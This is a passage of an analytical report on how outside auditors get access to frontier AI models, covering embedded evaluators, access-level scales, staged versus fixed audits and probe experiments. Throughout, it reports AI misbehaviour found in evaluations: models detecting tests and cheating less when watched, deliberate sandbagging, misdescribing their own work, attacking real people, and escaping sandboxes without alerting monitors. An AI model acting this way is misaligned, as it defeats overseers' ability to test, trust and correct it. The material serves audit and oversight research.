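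### Objections to embedding, and the replies

A company can embed only a limited number of evaluators, since they may need vetting, company devices, supervised workspaces and escorts. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that relatively few organisations are qualified to do the work. An API can serve thousands of researchers, some of whom will test for things that would not occur to a small team of safety specialists. The Forum's signatories want each company to take in several organisations with different expertise, and they see embedding as a complement to wider access for independent researchers. Charnock and colleagues expect growing demand to produce more evaluators, and standard contracts to make each assessment easier to set up. These replies are reasonable, but a company could still cite its embedded team as a reason to turn other researchers away.

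Evaluators who spend months inside a company may also come to share its views, and they depend on its goodwill to stay. OpenAI, for example, has to approve each member of Transluce's embedded team. Bak-Coleman's broader complaint, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), is that the same names recur across the Forum's member organisations, many of which grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds work on AI risk. He also finds close ties to the industry. The head of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

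The letter's rules on ownership and payment address part of this, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. The rules don't cover shared funders or careers that move between companies and evaluators. Some of that movement is hard to avoid, because people who know how to inspect an AI company have often worked in one. David Duvenaud, who signed the letter, once led an alignment evaluations team at Anthropic. He told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*, that evaluators must be independent. The same ties would exist if these organisations tested models through an API, so they are a reason to question the choice of auditor more than deep access. Goodfire is a harder case, because the main audience for its findings is OpenAI's own researchers, and to Mowshowitz its role looks a lot like contract work.

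Companies also have reason to fear that on-site evaluators will learn secrets that could help a rival. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators may overhear conversations, and that employees may tell them more in conversation than they would put in writing. Casper and colleagues answer that a company's own employees may pose the greater risk, because AI developers regularly try to recruit each other's researchers. They also point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, work on site at nuclear facilities. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods before an evaluator may join a competitor, similar to the one-year ban on some senior US bank examiners taking paid work at banks they supervised.

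The comparison with employees is fair for any one evaluator, but evaluators add to the number of people who know a company's secrets. An evaluator may also work inside several rival companies, as METR has at Anthropic and OpenAI, which a cooling-off period does not address. Confidentiality agreements can cover this, although Casper and colleagues think it unclear whether companies could enforce such terms as firmly against outsiders as against their own staff without outside legal structures.

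## The case for fixing the access level in advance

Some authors want the developer and the auditor to agree, before work begins, on a level of access that fits the model's risk and the audit's question, and to keep to it whatever turns up during the audit. They reason that a minor update to a customer-service chatbot may not need the same audit as a new model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who founded the AI auditing think tank AVERI, says in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) that he wants scrutiny "proportional to the actual impacts and risks of the technology".

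The expected harm from a defect that an audit misses is p × (1 − s) × H, where p is the chance that the model has a serious defect, s is the audit's sensitivity and H is the harm the defect would do. A staged audit with a defect trigger raises s after early results have raised p. An access level fixed in advance according to risk raises s wherever H is large, even if nobody has reason to suspect this particular model. At the same sensitivity, a 1 percent chance of a defect that would harm 10,000 people carries the same expected harm as a certain defect that would harm 100.

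The access an audit needs also depends on its question. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" (quoted by Charnock and colleagues). Under that standard, a fairness audit might need only queries, while a search for a backdoor would need far more access. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that AEF-1 doesn't require access to the development process, the code or the people who built the system. AEF-1 therefore suits questions about a model better than questions about a company.

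### Three levels for dangerous capability tests

In their January 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues separate three dimensions of access: the model itself, information about it, and time. Information covers the training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the company's internal tests and its safeguards. A company can share each kind in more or less detail. It might, for example, offer a bare assertion about its internal tests, a description of its methods, or the full reports and transcripts. The paper combines the three dimensions into three levels of access.

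| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Releases it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to checkpoints and a helpful-only version; chain of thought; safety filters on or off | Topics in the training data, system prompt, assertions about internal tests, design and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | A minor update, or a new model that poses low risk |
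| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, token probabilities, control of sampling and the filters' responses | Adds tool and sampling settings, and detailed test methods | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards an objective the auditor defines, and direct access to the filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

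Even AL1 gives an auditor much more access than a paying customer gets. The labels are less precise than the table. Charnock and colleagues describe AL2 as offering "substantial" information, but it provides no more than AL1 about training data or safeguards. AL2 also excludes activations, although their definition of grey-box access includes some.

A company can mix levels of access. If it doesn't want to hand over documents, it could open more of the model instead. If it can't give the auditor much time, it could provide token probabilities, which reduce the sampling the auditor has to do. But Charnock and colleagues don't think one dimension of access can fully replace another, and extra documents are of little use to an auditor who has no time to read them.

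They suggest which releases suit each level but don't define how large a jump is "significant" or when it becomes a step change. They also leave it to later research to determine which conditions, such as the level of risk, call for giving an evaluator deeper access. A developer and an auditor who adopt the scale still have to write the rule that assigns a model to a level.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

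Charnock and colleagues connect their access levels to the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to meet the AI Act's duties on models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. They treat three of the Code's terms as standards of appropriate access, matching AL1 to "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods.

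The Code's text only partly supports this. The glossary of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the Code, defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether by best practice, the state of the art or something newer. Access is therefore judged by whether it serves that purpose. The last three terms describe how advanced a method is, and the glossary doesn't link any of them to a depth of access.

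Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code, evaluation teams should have "adequate" access to the model, including, "as appropriate", activations, gradients and logits (the raw scores behind token probabilities), along with the version that has the fewest safeguards. Appendix 3.5 extends this to independent external evaluators. Charnock and colleagues put activations and gradients at AL3, beyond the state of the art, because they knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box access on a closed model. Yet the Code's drafters named both in the ordinary access clause. A signatory may still withhold them, and should consider security under the clause, but it should justify withholding them by the risk and the test, because the fact that no rival has offered as much access is a weak reason.

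AL1 looks too low as a general minimum. The drafters state in a recital that signatories will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Appendix 3.2 also requires state-of-the-art efforts to bring out a model's abilities and gives the example of fine-tuning, which starts at AL2. Charnock and colleagues themselves warn that best practice may not be enough to comply.

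AL1 is, however, more than the Code requires for some minor updates. In the Future of Life Institute's edition, Appendix 3.5 waives external evaluation for a "similarly safe or safer" model. Roughly, this is a model that scores no higher on relevant benchmarks than one the company has already assessed, raises no new risk scenario, and has no known change that would materially increase the risk.

The Future Society's *Determining state of the art AI risk management* points out that neither the Code nor the AI Act specifies what makes a safety practice state of the art, or who resolves competing claims about it. The term "best practice" is even more of a problem, because the Code defines it by what developers accept, so access to model weights won't become best practice if every developer withholds them.

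### Levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and more than 30 co-authors proposed a different scale, the AI Assurance Levels, which runs from AAL-1 (limited assurance) to AAL-4 (very high assurance). Kahn compares AAL-1 to the limited-access testing that companies already commission from outsiders. Bodkin and colleagues write that at AAL-2, auditors spend months examining a company's systems and its governance, security and safety processes, and can interview staff. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, such an audit should expose negligence, cherry-picked results, and gaps between a company's policies and its conduct.

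AAL-3 requires nearly all of the company's internal information. AAL-4 requires all of it, along with auditing that continues for years, and is meant to detect deception by the company. Kahn reports that AAL-4 would offer "treaty grade" assurance, enough to support an international agreement. Brundage and his co-authors urge developers of the most advanced models to seek AAL-1 audits immediately and to have AAL-2 audits within a year.

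An access level, such as AL2, ranks how much access an auditor has, while an assurance level, such as AAL-2, ranks how much confidence the audit provides. Each higher assurance level needs more access, but more access doesn't guarantee more assurance. An auditor with AL3 access who runs one badly designed test learns little from it. An AAL-2 audit should establish whether employees follow the company's policies, but even a thorough AL3 evaluation couldn't do that, because it includes no staff interviews. Little access can also be enough for near-certainty on a narrow point. For example, queries alone refuted the claim that the hospital model never recommends a dangerous combination of drugs.

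Other rating schemes separate the adequacy of access from the quality of the work. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), the lowest of four ratings means that the auditor had too little access to judge. The other three apply only when access was adequate and rank how well the work meets industry standards, so a company that gives full access can still get the second-lowest rating. If access to any one part of the evaluation is inadequate, the overall rating is the lowest.

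*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, has four levels of confidence in a safeguard, and the highest requires an independent party to verify the evidence. A team that measures its own safeguard can reach the third level at most, even though it presumably has all the access it wants.

### The companies' version

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of leading AI developers. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how members choose "fit-for-purpose" assessments. An outside assessor may confirm the company's own tests, test the model by independent methods, or supply expertise the company lacks, and the access depends on the job. To repeat a test, the assessor needs a near-identical version of the model, with the original prompts and scoring rules. An assessor who reviews whether a test measures what it should needs documents and may never query the model. An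 assessor who attacks the safeguards needs a model with the safeguards in place.

The depth of the assessment also depends on how close the model is to a capability threshold, the point at which a company's safety framework requires further safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough when a model is well below a threshold, and that independent testing may also be worthwhile when it is near or above one.

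This is a sensible way to match access to a question, but the company usually judges how close the model is to the threshold from its own tests. A company that underestimates its model will tend to commission the lighter check, which is less likely to reveal the mistake. The Forum would also give assessors only "the minimum information necessary", and lists training data and weights among the property to protect. It says a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful" for open-ended tests, whereas Charnock and colleagues include such a version even at their lowest access level.

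### One model under two contracts

Suppose a company claims that its new model gives no useful help with a hazardous laboratory procedure. The model scores 71 percent on a general science benchmark, up from its predecessor's 54. Under a fixed-level contract, a rise of more than 10 points counts as a significant jump, so the auditor has AL2 access from the first day. Under a staged contract, the auditor starts with queries and may fine-tune the model only if it answers more than 25 percent of 200 test questions correctly, or if its scores on two wordings of the questions differ by more than 10 points.

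The model answers 12 percent of the questions correctly in one wording and 14 percent in the other, and the staged audit ends there. The auditor with AL2 access fine-tunes the model on 60 of the questions, too few to teach the subject from scratch, and the model's score on the other 140 rises to 43 percent. The model had an ability that ordinary prompts didn't bring out, and the auditor under the staged contract never had the means to find it.

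Suppose that the predecessor had scored 66 percent, and that the new model answers 12 percent of the questions in one wording and 35 percent in the other. The five-point rise makes the model a minor update, so the fixed-level contract provides AL1 and the auditor can only report the discrepancy. The staged contract allows the auditor to fine-tune the model, because it bases access on what the auditor finds during the audit rather than on what the company knew beforehand.

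### What a fixed level gains and loses

If the access level is fixed in advance, the auditor doesn't have to negotiate for access during the audit, when the release date is close and the developer has the most to lose by agreeing. The developer can arrange security and staff beforehand, and the auditor can design tests for the access it will have. Deep access also doesn't imply that the developer is under suspicion, because auditors get it for every model in the same class. An insurer or investor can demand a particular level before any work starts, and Kahn reports that Brundage expects both to push for audits.

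Some of the bargaining just moves to the beginning, though, because a developer has a strong incentive to argue that its model is a minor update. The measure of risk may also fail. If the predecessor scored 97 percent on a benchmark, no successor can improve on it by more than 3 points. Levels tied to releases also don't cover a model that causes harm while the company is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

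If the access level is too low, a contract without escalation gives the auditor no way to get more access. The auditor can report what it could not examine, but by then the developer may be ready to release the model.

### A risk-based start with triggers above it

A hybrid contract sets the starting level by risk and adds triggers that can raise it. In the earlier figures, queries flag 60 percent of the models with a visible defect but only 2 percent of those with a backdoor, and weight access confirms 90 percent of the defective models it is used on. Suppose the risk rule gives weight access from the start to a share r of models, here 20 percent, and defects are equally common in the rest. The hybrid then confirms r × s₂ + (1 − r) × s₁ × s₂ of the defective models, where s₁ is the share that queries flag and s₂ is the share that weight access confirms.

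| Contract | Visible defects confirmed | Backdoors confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Staged | 54% | 1.8% |
| Fixed level | 18% | 18% |
| Hybrid | 61% | 19% |

The hybrid does best on both, but it still misses about four in five backdoors. A risk level reflects how much harm a model could do, which may have little to do with whether someone has tampered with its training data. But the percentages understate the value of the risk rule, because the models it opens to wider access are those whose failure would do the most harm.

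The Code of Practice structures a company's own assessments similarly. Under Measure 1.2 in the Future of Life Institute's edition, signatories run lighter tests at set points, such as a given amount of training compute, and assess the model more broadly or deeply if the results warrant it. They also carry out a full assessment before release, regardless of the lighter tests' results. The measure doesn't widen an outside auditor's access.

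The hybrid depends on triggers that work. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) identifies several reasons why emergency rules miss incidents, and three of them apply to audits by analogy. Some rules require confirmed harm before anyone acts on a risk. Similarly, an audit contract might require proof of a dangerous ability before allowing the test that could prove it. Other rules use legal thresholds that nobody can test in practice, and a trigger such as "a material increase in risk" would have the same problem unless the parties specify how to measure it. Rules that assess each event separately can also miss harm that accumulates, so a contract might let several small discrepancies count together toward a trigger.

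The parties also have to decide which side uncertain results count against. *R-BED* credits a safeguard's measured effectiveness only if the pessimistic end of the estimate meets a threshold fixed in advance. Under the same rule for a trigger, 2,000 clean answers from the hospital model would not be enough to show that it meets its limit of 1 dangerous answer in 10,000. The auditor would move up a level unless the developer allowed enough further queries to settle the question. A developer that wants to keep its model closed would therefore have a reason to allow them.

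## Whether a query-only stage can reveal what would justify the next

An audit that starts with queries uses them as a screening test. Doctors use mammograms to decide who should have a biopsy, which can then diagnose breast cancer. If the mammogram misses a woman's tumour, she doesn't get the biopsy that would have found it. A staged audit that widens access only when queries reveal a defect can fail in the same way, and how often it does depends on the sensitivity of the queries.

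### What two stages can find

As before, s₁ is the share of defective models that queries flag, and s₂ is the share of those flagged models in which deep tests confirm the defect. A two-stage audit finds at most s₁ × s₂ of the defective models, and fewer if some flagged models never get a deep audit, for instance because the release date comes first. Even perfect deep tests can't raise that share above s₁.

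In an illustrative case, an auditor has 1,000 models to check, and 50 of them have a defect. Queries flag 60 percent of the defective models and 5 percent of the sound ones, so 30 defective models and about 48 sound ones go on to a deep audit. Deep audits catch 90 percent of defects, so the auditor finds 27. With deep access to all 1,000 models, the auditor would find 45. Staging finds three-fifths as many defects with less than a tenth of the deep audits. Of the 23 defects it misses, 20 are in models that the queries never flagged.

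The figure of 27 assumes that defects which are easy to see in a model's outputs are no easier than others to find with deep tests. Auditors would normally measure the 90 percent on a general sample of defective models, not only on those that queries flag. Across all 50, the deep tests miss 5. If all 5 are among the 30 flagged models, the staged audit finds 25 defects, and if none are, it finds 30.

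### Opening some models at random

A contract can also require the auditor to send a random share r of the unflagged models to the second stage. Queries miss a share 1 − s₁ of the defective models, and the random draw picks up a share r of those, so the audit finds [s₁ + (1 − s₁)r] × s₂ of the defects. With r at 10 percent, the audit finds (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) × 0.9, or 57.6 percent, of the defects, about 29 of the 50. The auditor carries out about 170 deep audits instead of 78 and finds roughly 2 more defects.

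Finding each extra defect therefore takes about 51 random audits, compared with 3 audits of flagged models. That number stays the same however many random audits the contract requires, because the draw ignores the query results. If finding one more defect is worth more than 51 deep audits, the auditor should open all the models; otherwise, the defects found don't justify the random audits. A rate of 10 percent makes sense on those grounds only when there are too few auditors to do more.

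But a random draw also gives the auditor direct evidence of what the queries miss, because it opens models that passed them. That evidence builds slowly. In the example, 20 defective models pass the queries, and 92 random audits still have about a 15 percent chance of confirming none of those defects. Under a pure defect trigger, a developer with something to hide knows that a model with clean outputs will stay closed. A random draw removes that assurance, which changes the developer's incentives.

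The draw helps most with defects that queries rarely reveal. If queries flag only 2 percent of the 50 defective models, as in the earlier figures for backdoors, staging alone finds about 1. A 10 percent draw raises that to about 5, and each extra defect takes about 22 random audits to find.

The auditor could instead use the additional audits on models whose query results looked odd but fell short of the trigger. A lower trigger might, for example, flag 70 percent of the defective models and 15 percent of the sound ones.

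| Contract | Deep audits | Defects found, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Staged | About 78 | 27 |
| Staged, with a 10% random draw | About 170 | About 29 |
| Staged, with a lower trigger | About 178 | 31 or 32 |
| Deep access for all | 1,000 | 45 |

Lowering the trigger does better than a random draw if the extra models it flags are more likely to be defective than the average model that passed at the original trigger. In this example, 5 percent of the extra models are defective, compared with about 2 percent of all those that passed. But if no query contains a backdoor's phrase, the faulty model's outputs look like those of a sound one, and a lower trigger picks it out no better than chance. If a model behaves especially well under test, a lower trigger could do worse than chance. A contract that has to cover both visible and hidden defects could combine a lower trigger with a small random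 draw for the hidden ones.

### Models that recognise tests

The 60 percent in the example is made up. Nobody has measured s₁ for a real audit, but there is evidence about what lowers it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, describes a weakening of several properties that let people see what a model is doing. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96 percent of runs in one AISI pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

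*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, found that several Chinese models also recognise tests. One of them, Kimi K2.6, scored 60 percent on the lab's measure.

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would anywhere else, in which case s₁ doesn't change. In one small experiment, though, recognition seemed to affect behaviour. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, with and without a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the cheating rate from 34 percent to 7 percent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 percent to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single task.

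A drop of that size would make an auditor much more likely to miss harmful behavior. If a model does something harmful in 1 percent of ordinary runs, an auditor who makes 300 runs has a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If the model does it only a fifth as often under test, that chance falls to 45 percent.

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the evaluation's purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

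On those tasks, an auditor would get false alarms more often than false negatives. False alarms don't lower s₁, but they make the screening less useful. If queries flagged 20 percent of the sound models in the example instead of 5, the auditor would need 220 deep audits to find the same 27 defects.

The two results concern different models and tasks, so both could be right. Together they suggest that an auditor can't correct for test recognition with a fixed allowance, because the direction of the error depends on what the model takes the test to measure.

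*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a review of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits by investigators who had tools for reading a model's internals. In 43 percent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the readings linked the model's recognition that it was being tested to a specific choice it made, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema criticizes Anthropic for not reporting whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. An auditor limited to queries couldn't have produced the 43 percent figure, and would see recognition only when the model wrote about it or behaved differently because of it.

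*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a passage from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 that describes preliminary testing by Apollo Research. Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model wrote so often about being tested that Apollo drew little from the result. The audit would end there under a defect trigger, which grants more access only if the auditor finds a defect, but Apollo would have good grounds to ask for more access under an insufficiency trigger, which grants it when the existing access can't settle the question.

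But if recognising a test were enough to trigger deeper access, a model that considers the possibility of a test in 96 percent of runs would always trigger it. The query stage would then not screen the most capable models, and the contract would in effect grant deep access from the start. A difference in behaviour is a better trigger. The auditor can run the same task with and without signs of a test and ask for more access if the results differ by an agreed amount, as in the earlier hacking example. peralice found the drop in Fable 5.2's cheating with queries alone. The comparison fails if the model takes both versions for a test.

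The contract should also prevent the developer from dismissing bad behaviour because the model thought the situation was unreal. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

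### Models that underperform on purpose

A model that conceals what it can do is sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect this. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. They trained two to underperform on at least one test unless a hidden cue was present, and the other three were benign. They also gave some models odd but harmless habits that might look suspicious. A blue team of the same size had to find the sandbagging models.

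The teams began with a trial game on simpler models, in which the red team made little effort. The blue team had 40 person-hours and could use only prompts and transcripts, so this round was the closest to a query-only audit. They missed one of the two sandbagging models.

In the final game, the red team tried to win. The blue team spent 160 person-hours on its first phase. It could also read the models' activations, but it relied mainly on transcripts and prompts. It classified only one of the five models correctly, catching one sandbagger but missing the other and wrongly suspecting all three benign models. It concluded that the only model fit for release was the sandbagger it had missed.

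In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed and stopped suspecting one benign model. But they became less sure about the one they had caught before, and finished with two of the five models right.

All five models went through both phases of this game. In a staged audit with the same verdicts, only four would have advanced to the second phase, and the one left out would have been the sandbagger that the training access exposed. The other sandbagger would have advanced, but the blue team would then have dropped their case against it. A staged audit would therefore have confirmed neither sandbagger, although each phase of the game caught one. The blue team might have done better with one fewer model to examine, since Taylor and colleagues found afterwards that a test they had no time to run would probably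 have caught the second sandbagger.

The first phase also saved little work, because it flagged four out of five models. Screening saves work when queries separate defective models from sound ones, but here the harmless habits made sound models look defective.

These results can't supply a value for s₁. Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models and a single blue team are too few to estimate detection rates. Only four of the ten models were sandbaggers. Researchers would need to test about 92 defective models to estimate a sensitivity of about 60 percent to within 10 percentage points at 95 percent confidence.

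The red team also built the sandbagging in directly, as a dishonest developer might. A model that learned to sandbag on its own might be easier to catch, because it might write down its reasoning, or harder, because it could adapt to the auditor's methods. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of an AISI report, notes that models could sandbag when prompted to, but that there was not yet evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously. As of early 2026, then, deliberate underperformance had exposed a weakness in auditors' methods more than a known defect in the models on sale.

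### Rare inputs and short deadlines

A query stage can also miss defects in an honest model if they appear rarely. If a defect appears in a share q of the prompts the auditor draws from, n independent queries reveal it with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. To reach the 60 percent sensitivity in the example, the auditor needs about 9,200 queries for a defect that appears once in 10,000 prompts, and about 916,000 for one that appears once in a million.

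Even those numbers hold only if the auditor is sampling the right kind of prompt. AISI found one revealing situation by accident, when its staff misconfigured a cybersecurity test and made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert but caused no damage. Testers who had set only solvable tasks might never have seen the model go that far.

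Auditors often have little time to search. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that a commercial model's rate limits may leave testers with too few answers for a statistically significant result. At 1,000 queries a day, the 9,200 queries above would take more than nine days.

Someone also has to read the answers, or check the program that reads them. After skimming the Fable 5.2 transcripts that an automated grader had marked as cheating, peralice at first assumed the grader was faulty. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions, giving numbers slightly different from those in its code. The evidence was in the outputs, but a hurried auditor could easily have missed it.

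### Which defects outputs show well

An auditor can readily see a defect in a model's outputs if it appears often and the model behaves the same way under test as in use. It also helps if the output is itself the harm, as with unequal loan offers or dangerous medical advice, because the auditor doesn't have to infer anything from it. Cheating on tasks is often visible too, since a transcript records what the model did. AISI uses an automated monitor to search transcripts for cheating, and treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

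For defects like these, a staged audit may find almost as many as deep access for all. If queries flagged 95 percent of the 50 defective models instead of 60 percent, with the same false alarms, the staged audit would find about 43 defects with 95 deep audits. Deep audits of all 1,000 models would find 2 more.

A model's outputs are a poor guide to backdoors, abilities it conceals, behavior it avoids when it detects a test, and most claims about its training data.

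An auditor therefore needs a separate estimate of s₁ for each kind of defect. For bias or bad advice, the contract can make deeper access depend on a suspicious result. For backdoors and concealed abilities, such a result is too unlikely to rely on, so the auditor needs another route to deeper access, such as a random draw or a rule based on risk.

### A stronger first stage without the weights

People who favour staging can reply that these results understate what queries can reveal. Query access can include the chain of thought, a helpful-only version of the model and the option to switch off the safety filters. Charnock and colleagues include all three in even the lowest of their three proposed access levels. The chain of thought may mention that the prompt could be a test, or contain a correct answer that the model's final response leaves out.

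Access to a model's chain of thought can also expose defects that its final answers conceal. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, was significantly more likely than Claude Opus 4.6 to give outputs that were misleading compared with its chain of thought. An auditor who saw only the outputs could not have made that comparison.

If such access raised s₁ from 60 to 80 percent in the original example, without causing more false alarms, the staged audit would find 36 defects with about 88 deep audits. The 10 extra deep audits would find 9 more defects, a far better return than from the random draw. Developers who want to keep their weights closed therefore have good reason to offer unfiltered models and full reasoning at the first stage.

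This helps more when a model writes down more of its thinking, but recent models need to write down less. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, but struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models leave content out without being instructed to.

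An auditor who sees only a model's actions may miss more with newer models than with earlier ones. In AISI's least protected simulated sandbox (a closed environment that limits what a model can reach), 45 percent of the escape attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without alerting a monitor that could not read the model's reasoning, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

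Training a model not to refuse, which makes it "helpful-only", removes open refusals, but Taylor and colleagues warn that it could accidentally teach the model to underperform without saying so. In their study, this kind of training did not remove the sandbagging that the red team had built in. A low score from a helpful-only model is better evidence of inability than a low score from the ordinary version, but the model may still be sandbagging.

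In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how audits and monitoring could deteriorate as models improve. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misconduct that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

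An estimate of s₁ from last year's models may therefore be too high for this year's. If a contract relies on written reasoning to make the first stage strong enough, the auditor should measure how much each new model can do without it, which requires only queries. Under the contract, a large rise can then trigger internals access.

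## What each deeper step adds to what auditors find

Access beyond queries helps an auditor only if it reveals more than further queries would. To measure the difference, researchers have to give the same auditor different amounts of access to the same models. Goyal and colleagues did this in November 2026 for three kinds of audit. Other researchers have planted defects in models and compared auditors, or auditing tools, with different access to those models.

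### Trading access for queries and computing power

In all three audits, Goyal and colleagues use a probe in place of the auditor, as they did to estimate fairness gaps. They train the probe on cases with known answers, such as whether a reply is a lie, and score it on new cases.

Goyal and colleagues widen a probe's access to a model in stages, from the output inwards. At the lowest level, the probe sees only the model's final answer. At the next, it also sees the raw scores or token probabilities behind that answer. Deeper levels add activations from the hidden layers, the successive steps of computation between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output. The researchers also vary the probe's data, measured by the number of queries or transcripts it can use, and its computing power, measured by its number of parameters. They score every combination of access, data and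 computing power, and repeat each one 64 times with different random seeds to distinguish the effect of access from chance.

If an auditor with narrow access and many queries scores as well as one with wide access and few queries, more queries can substitute for wider access on that task. Each score is a lower bound on what an auditor can achieve with those resources, because a better-designed probe might achieve more with them.

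### Fairness gaps

In the fairness audits, the error is the average distance between the probe's estimate of a model's fairness gap and the true gap. Wider access cut this error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries.

The gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so they already contain the information the auditor needs. Much of the error comes from which inputs the auditor happens to send. That part shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, so going from 4 queries to 100 cuts it to about a fifth.

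Language models may be harder to judge this way. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a test that changes how a language model represents a chosen concept internally and checks whether its predictions change. The test often found substantial bias where an ordinary comparison of inputs and outputs found little. Another query test, which altered the inputs differently, also found bias that the ordinary one had missed. In those cases better queries would have been enough, but the auditor needed access to the model's internals to learn that the original queries were inadequate.

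### Swapped answers

Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant. The developer finds a very similar applicant whom the model accepts, and gives the auditor that result instead. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers and swapped their answers this way. To make each swap hard to spot, they used the closest input on which the model reached the opposite decision with similar confidence.

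They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen swapped answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 means the probe does no better than guessing, and 1.0 means it separates the two perfectly.

An auditor who saw only the decisions scored about 0.50, however many queries it sent and however large its probe. On average, access to the raw score behind the decision added 0.08, and the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added 0.05, plausibly because it retains details of the input that later layers have lost. That brought the average to about 0.69, still far from reliable. More queries, up to about 100 per model, helped only auditors with access to more than the decision.

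A real auditor has other ways to catch a swap. It can compare the answers with those from an ordinary customer's account, as in the hospital example. If it can run the weights itself, it doesn't need the developer's report, provided those are the weights in use. The developer in the experiment also handed over the other input's activations unaltered. Goyal and colleagues expect forging activations to be harder than flipping an answer, but an auditor would need a more sophisticated probe to detect the forgery.

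### Lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asks the model whether a statement is true, and a hidden instruction tells the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model answers incorrectly when told to deceive but otherwise answers correctly about the same statement. The probe's input includes the question and the reply but not the instruction.

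Access mattered most, but nearly all of the benefit came from the hidden layer nearest the output, which added 0.13 to the AUROC on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, so an auditor who wants to detect this kind of lie has little reason to ask for all of a model's activations.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
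| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

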